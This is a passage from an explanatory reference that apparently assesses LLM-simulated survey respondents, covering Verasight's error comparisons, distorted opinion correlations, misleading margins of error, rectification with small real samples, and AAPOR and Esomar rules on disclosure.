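Replacing a real survey entirely with simulated respondents saves the most money but removes the means of finding errors in the simulated answers. Researchers who want to check for those errors can keep a smaller real survey, which gives up part of the saving.

Polling firms that have announced plans mostly keep real people involved. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) describes a project with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Since autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel have given in-depth interviews, which are used to build the personas. Gallup says it won't use the simulated answers in its published estimates or in place of real people in its tracking surveys. YouGov sells simulated versions of its panel members and has real members check the results. It warns that simulated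 answers used alone can't reliably track shifts in opinion or carry a margin of error. Ipsos is building and testing similar panels with a Stanford laboratory.

The central-bank studies described earlier were trials. Companies' private use of simulated respondents is harder to judge. Simile publishes endorsements from executives at Banco Itaú, a Brazilian bank, and Garnett Station Partners, an investment firm. Endorsements don't show which decisions depended on simulated answers or how those decisions turned out.

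### Group errors that cancel out

Verasight has published several detailed comparisons of simulated and real answers. The firm sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulation looks bad, but it publishes its method and the errors for each question.

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, turned 1,500 respondents to a Verasight poll into personas listing their demographic traits and politics. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, did the same for 2,000 people and a much wider range of questions. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, then tried to build the strongest version of this method they could. The table shows the average gap between the percentages of real and simulated respondents who chose each answer.

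| Verasight test | Model | Questions | National error | Error within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o mini | Trump's job approval | 4 points | 8 points, by race and age |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 52 on many subjects | 14.5 points | not given |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 16 on politics | 6.6 points | 10.4 to 13.8 points, by party |

In the 2025 test, 39% of simulated respondents approved of Trump's performance, close to the 42% of real respondents who did. But 85% of the simulated Black respondents disapproved, compared with 70% of the real ones. A campaign that used the simulation would have underestimated how many Black voters were open to Trump.

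The June test had the opposite fault. Simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough. Such errors can cancel out in the national figure. For example, if the parties are the same size and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, simulated shares of 78% and 22% still give the correct national figure of 50%, although each party's figure is off by 12 points.

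The design of the June test may explain much of this flattening. Its personas came from census records, which don't include politics. Morris and colleagues therefore predicted each persona's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographic and local facts, using a separate statistical model for each. Unless something else linked these predictions, simulated Democrats would be conservatives or Trump voters more often than real Democrats are, and their answers would be more mixed as a result. The 2025 personas had real people's combinations of party and ideology, and their answers tended to be too polarised. Verasight's results are therefore better evidence that group figures are unreliable than that they are always too flat.

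The January test comes closest to the question of personal circumstances. The average error was 12.1 points on politics, 23.4 points on health care, and about 30 points on a question about people's own experience of inadequate medical care. The personas listed traits such as age, income, state and past vote, but no medical history, so the model could not identify who had received inadequate care.

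All three tests used models that OpenAI has since surpassed. Morris and colleagues found little difference between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, and combining GPT with Claude didn't help. Giving every persona a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because all the simulated respondents' answers moved towards the national picture it described.

Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports a more favourable result. Researchers led by the London School of Economics surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services and found that simulated results can fall within the range of the seven. Electric Twin, which sells simulated data, supported the study, so there are commercial interests on both sides. The test is also fairly lenient, because two of the seven services recruited through Facebook and Instagram, and simulated results fall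 more easily within a wide range of real ones.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Researchers often use surveys to find out which opinions go together, such as whether people who fear losing their jobs also plan to spend less. A simulation can get the average answer to each question right and still get the link between the answers wrong.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested this with 28 language models and 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated, using a method designed for questions with only a few answer options. They then measured how much of the variation in all 52 answers a single underlying scale could explain. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, and there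 are k questions, that share is:

> share explained = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of about 12%, and 0.3 gives about 31%. A high share means that one fact about a person, such as how conservative they are, predicts much of what else they think.

The simulated answers were much more predictable in this way than the real ones. When Barrie and Cerina removed the influence of the persona's traits, the links between answers weakened far more for the models than for people. So the simulated opinions are correlated largely because they all follow from the same few traits. The models also overstated the main dimension of opinion and missed smaller ones that cut across it.

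A party looking for voters who want both higher benefits and less immigration would probably find too few of them in a simulated panel. An economist using one could overestimate how strongly worry about jobs correlates with plans to save.

### Five thousand answers with the same error

A real poll's margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. For a random sample of n people, it is about:

> margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

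Here p is the share of respondents who give a particular answer. If p is 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points for 500 people and 1.4 for 5,000.

When Morris and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error only fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. A real random sample of 5,000 would miss by about 0.6 points on average on an evenly split question. Reporting a margin of error of 1.4 points for the simulated poll would therefore greatly understate its error. Adding personas reduces only the random variation between simulated answers, and the error came from the model and the personas themselves.

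This is why *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing the number of people who answered and advises against publishing the number of simulated answers. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, wrote it.

### What a policymaker loses

A simulated panel that leaves out people with unusual beliefs can produce a bad forecast even when its average answer is right. Suppose 90 of 100 households think they have a 2% chance of losing a job this year, and the other ten think they have a 50% chance. The average is 6.8%. If households cancel big purchases once the chance passes 30%, ten of them will cancel. In a simulated panel where everyone answers about 7%, the average is right but nobody cancels, so a finance ministry using that panel would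 see no reason to expect a fall in car sales.

Beliefs also matter more in some households than in others. Economists who add up households' responses need to know who holds which belief, because:

> average change in spending = average sensitivity × average belief + covariance of sensitivity and belief

Sensitivity is how much a household changes its spending for each point of inflation it expects. In the fictional ten households from the start of this reference, lower earners forecast 6% inflation and higher earners 2%, while the simulated figures were 4.4% and 3.6%. Suppose each expected point leads a lower earner to cut spending by $40 a month and a higher earner by $10. The average cut is $130 using the households' own forecasts and $106 using the simulated ones, although both sets of forecasts average 4%. The whole error comes from the covariance between expected inflation and sensitivity,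 which a model of the economy with a single average belief leaves out. This example illustrates Moll's argument for using survey evidence on how beliefs differ.

Simulated surveys can also miss people who have just had a shock because the personas are out of date. The June 2026 Verasight test drew its personas from 2023 census records. The personas included whether each person's finances had improved or worsened over the past year, but a statistical model predicted this from demographic and local facts. Someone laid off in February 2026 would get the same persona as a similar neighbour who kept their job. A government deciding whether to extend unemployment benefits needs to compare people in these two situations.

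Telling the model about the event doesn't guarantee a realistic answer either. The leading models overestimated how much of a 10% raise households would spend, so a policymaker can't scale up simulated responses on the assumption that they are always too small.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Rectification uses a small real survey to measure the simulation's error and then removes it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compare two versions. The simpler one is:

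> corrected average = average simulated answer in a large group + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in a small sample

Suppose a central bank has personas for 10,000 people, whose simulated inflation forecasts average 3.5%. It also interviews 300 other people chosen at random from the same population and simulates their answers too. Their real answers average 5.9% and their simulated ones 3.6%, so the simulation is 2.3 points too low. Adding 2.3 points to the original 3.5% gives a corrected average of 5.8%.

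The correction removes the error on average, however bad the model is. But a bad model makes the result less precise, as the variance shows:

> variance of the corrected average = variance of simulated answers ÷ N + variance of (real answer − simulated answer) ÷ n

N is the number of simulated people and n the number of real ones. Simulating more people shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which depends on the 300 interviews. Without simulation, the variance would be that of the real answers divided by n. So the simulation helps only if its errors vary less from person to person than the answers do. A model that is exactly 2 points too low for everyone does no harm, because its errors don't vary.

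The second version multiplies every simulated answer by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

> corrected average = λ × average simulated answer + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

> variance = λ² × variance of simulated answers ÷ N + variance of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) ÷ n

A weight of 1 gives the simpler version, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation. The researcher uses the real sample to find the weight that gives the lowest estimated variance.

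### What simulation adds to 300 interviews

In the New York Fed's panel, age, education, income and sex explain 4.1% of the variation in inflation forecasts. If the bank had the perfect predictor described earlier for those traits and could simulate as many people as it liked, its prediction errors would have 95.9% of the variance of the real answers. Adding the simulated answers would then make the 300 interviews as informative as about 313 (300 ÷ 0.959).

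Adding unlimited simulated answers therefore improves precision about as much as 13 more interviews would. With a standard deviation of 11.2 points, the margin of error on the average forecast falls from 1.27 points to 1.24. The New York Fed pays respondents $15 for each completed questionnaire, so 13 more interviews would cost $195 in respondent payments.

The same calculation works for any model if we know the correlation r between its answers and those of the matching real people. With the best weight and unlimited simulated people, the gain is:

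> extra interviews = n × r² ÷ (1 − r²)

The table applies this to correlations from earlier sections.

| Simulated answers | Correlation with real people | Worth of unlimited answers, on top of 300 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| British inflation forecasts, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.05 | under 1 interview |
| American inflation forecasts, perfect predictor from four traits | 0.20 | 13 interviews |
| European social attitudes, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 26 interviews |
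| Older Europeans' chances of survival, detailed personas | 0.50 | 100 interviews |
| German household panel, best version | 0.59 | 160 interviews |

The last two rows look much better, but those personas contained well over a hundred earlier answers from each person. The bank would need such records for the large simulated group as well, so the extra answers would cost much more than they seem to. Rectification makes most sense for an organisation that already runs a detailed panel and wants to add a question. It could ask 300 members the new question and simulate the other members' answers.

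Making simulated answers vary as much as real ones can make rectification worse at estimating the average. An earlier section described adding random noise to the perfect predictor's answers so that their spread matched the real one. In the simple version of rectification, this noise doubles the variance of the errors, from about 120 to 241, and the 300 interviews give only as much precision as about 156 would without the simulation. The weighted version would avoid this loss by cutting λ to about 0.04, which leaves the simulation with almost no effect on the estimate.

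### Rectification on real surveys

Krsteski and colleagues tried both versions on three American survey questions. One asked people what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, which gives a calorie count. The other two asked whether people live better than their parents did and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The four language models they used, including GPT-4o mini, are small and now old. Each correction used 100 real answers.

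In the table, error is the gap between the estimated and true averages, as a percentage of the true average. A precision change of +7% means 100 interviews became as informative as 107.

| How the answers were simulated | Error, uncorrected | Error, weighted correction | Precision, simple correction | Precision, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 55.6% | 4.3% | −32% | +4% |
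| Personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | −36% | +7% |
| Model trained on the same survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 2.8% | −37% | +2% |
| Model trained on other survey questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | −43% | +1% |

With the simple correction, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 interviews alone, for every method and every question. The weighted correction always helped, but the largest gain was 14%, for calories.

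The fall in error is impressive, but it is mostly due to the real interviews. The average weight on the simulated answers was about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected figures were close to plain averages of 100 real answers. The main results don't show the error of those 100 answers alone, but we can put a limit on it for the Supreme Court question. Answers averaged 3.57 on a scale of 1 to 4, so their standard deviation can't be more than 1.05, and 100 real answers should miss by less than 3% on average. The four corrected estimates missed by 3.1% to 7.7%.

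Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers about food between training the model and correcting it. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model's errors on people it was trained on don't reliably predict its errors on others. The estimate was most accurate with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training slightly increased the gain in precision but made the estimate less accurate. The researchers recommend using most of the answers for correction, but warn that the best split will vary with the data.

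To estimate the average answer to one question, it would be better still to skip training and average all the real answers. The gains in precision were at most about 2%, and they must be relative to using only the answers left for correction. Training on 200 of 1,000 answers and correcting with the other 800 therefore gives roughly the precision of 800 interviews, while averaging all the answers would give the precision of 1,000. If only 200 answers were left for correction, the model would have to explain more than 80% of the variation in what people eat to match the precision of 1,000, and no trait in the data had a correlation above 0.22 with calories. Training makes more sense with answers from earlier years, because they can't be used to measure this year's average.

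Rectification also does little to correct differences between groups. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated calorie counts to match the corrected average, the error fell for six of the seven groups but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Applying the same shift to everyone can't fix errors that differ between groups. In the ten fictional households, the real and simulated averages are both 4%, so the correction is zero and the simulated income gap stays at a fifth of its real size.

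A researcher can correct the simulated answers for each group separately, but this requires enough real interviews in each group. If a group has 30 of the 300 interviews, the margin of error on its average inflation forecast is about 4 percentage points. If 2% of people have recently lost a job, the 300 interviews will include about six of them.

### What professional bodies require

The AAPOR task force included researchers from Gallup, Pew, Microsoft, universities and the US Census Bureau, though they wrote in a personal capacity. One of its two chairs, Marlar, also co-wrote Gallup's account of its own project. Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They list three uses, from least to most risky: testing a questionnaire before real people see it, filling in missing answers, and replacing respondents altogether. They think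 a fully simulated sample is particularly risky because it can look plausible while getting the differences between and within groups wrong.

AAPOR's Executive Council unanimously approved a revised ethics code and put it to a vote of members, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters*. In the June 2026 text, AAPOR (2026) states that simulated respondents are not research "participants" and that a study of public opinion must identify any cases that AI created. It also says researchers shouldn't use words such as "poll" and "survey" for simulated data. The task force wants studies to disclose what the AI did and how people checked it. These rules make simulated results easier to recognise but don't set a standard for their accuracy.

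The international code shared by Esomar, a research-industry association, and the International Chamber of Commerce also explicitly covers simulated data and personas since its 2025 revision, as Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* notes. Guidance from the American trade body, the Insights Association's *Code in Action*, deals with the people whose records become personas. Someone who agreed to answer a health survey may not expect a model to go on answering for them, so researchers should consider whether the original consent covers that use.

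### Drafting questions, planning experiments and filling gaps

Simulated respondents are most useful where a wrong answer does little harm. Before a survey goes out, a researcher can run hundreds of personas through the questionnaire to find instructions that send people to the wrong question or combinations of answers that leave them with no next question. Rothschild and colleagues see this as a faster way to catch such faults than pilot interviews. The simulated answers only need to be varied enough to reach every branch. Even Morris, who otherwise rejects simulated polls, accepts them for testing software.

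Simulated respondents are worse at revealing questions that people can't answer. On a question about zoning laws in the 2025 Verasight test, 29% of real respondents said they didn't know or weren't sure, and no simulated respondent did. The simulation also put support for looser zoning at 59%, compared with 28% among real respondents. By June 2026, Morris and colleagues were giving the model expected rates of "don't know" answers, such as 18% to 35% on obscure policies. This helps only if the researcher already knows roughly how obscure a question is.

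Simulation can help researchers choose which of several messages to test on people in an experiment. GPT-4.1 reproduced when facts about inflation change people's forecasts most, which is some evidence for this. Bisbee and co-authors found that simulation is a poor guide to how many people the experiment needs, because simulated answers vary too little. Past surveys are a free source of data on how much real answers vary.

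Filling gaps is harder to justify, because older methods often do it better. When someone in a panel skips a month, their previous answer is a strong guess, and no model in HouseholdBench predicted people's stated probabilities more accurately. When people skip a question, a statistical model trained on the other respondents can predict their answers, and a random forest did this better than three language models for the Taiwanese voters. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the risk is greatest when simulated people stand in for groups with few or no real respondents. They also suspect that models are worst at simulating the people who cost the most to reach, so simulation would save the most money where its answers are least reliable.

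Language models have a clearer advantage on new questions, for which no real answers exist to train another method. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific, which recruits real people for research, compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans. Prolific's researchers concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but can't replace measurement, though the company has the same kind of commercial interest as Verasight. Teams that want to check a method before relying on it can use the benchmark from Chen and Zhu (2026), *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which compares language models with simpler predictors on two large surveys.

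Gallup's early results were good enough to continue the work, particularly on questions close to the subjects of its interviews. Marlar and Ritter plan to measure how accuracy falls as questions move away from those subjects, and how quickly it falls as the world changes. They could also study changes in people's lives by interviewing the same members again and comparing the simulation's errors for those who had lost a job or become ill since the first interview with its errors for the rest.
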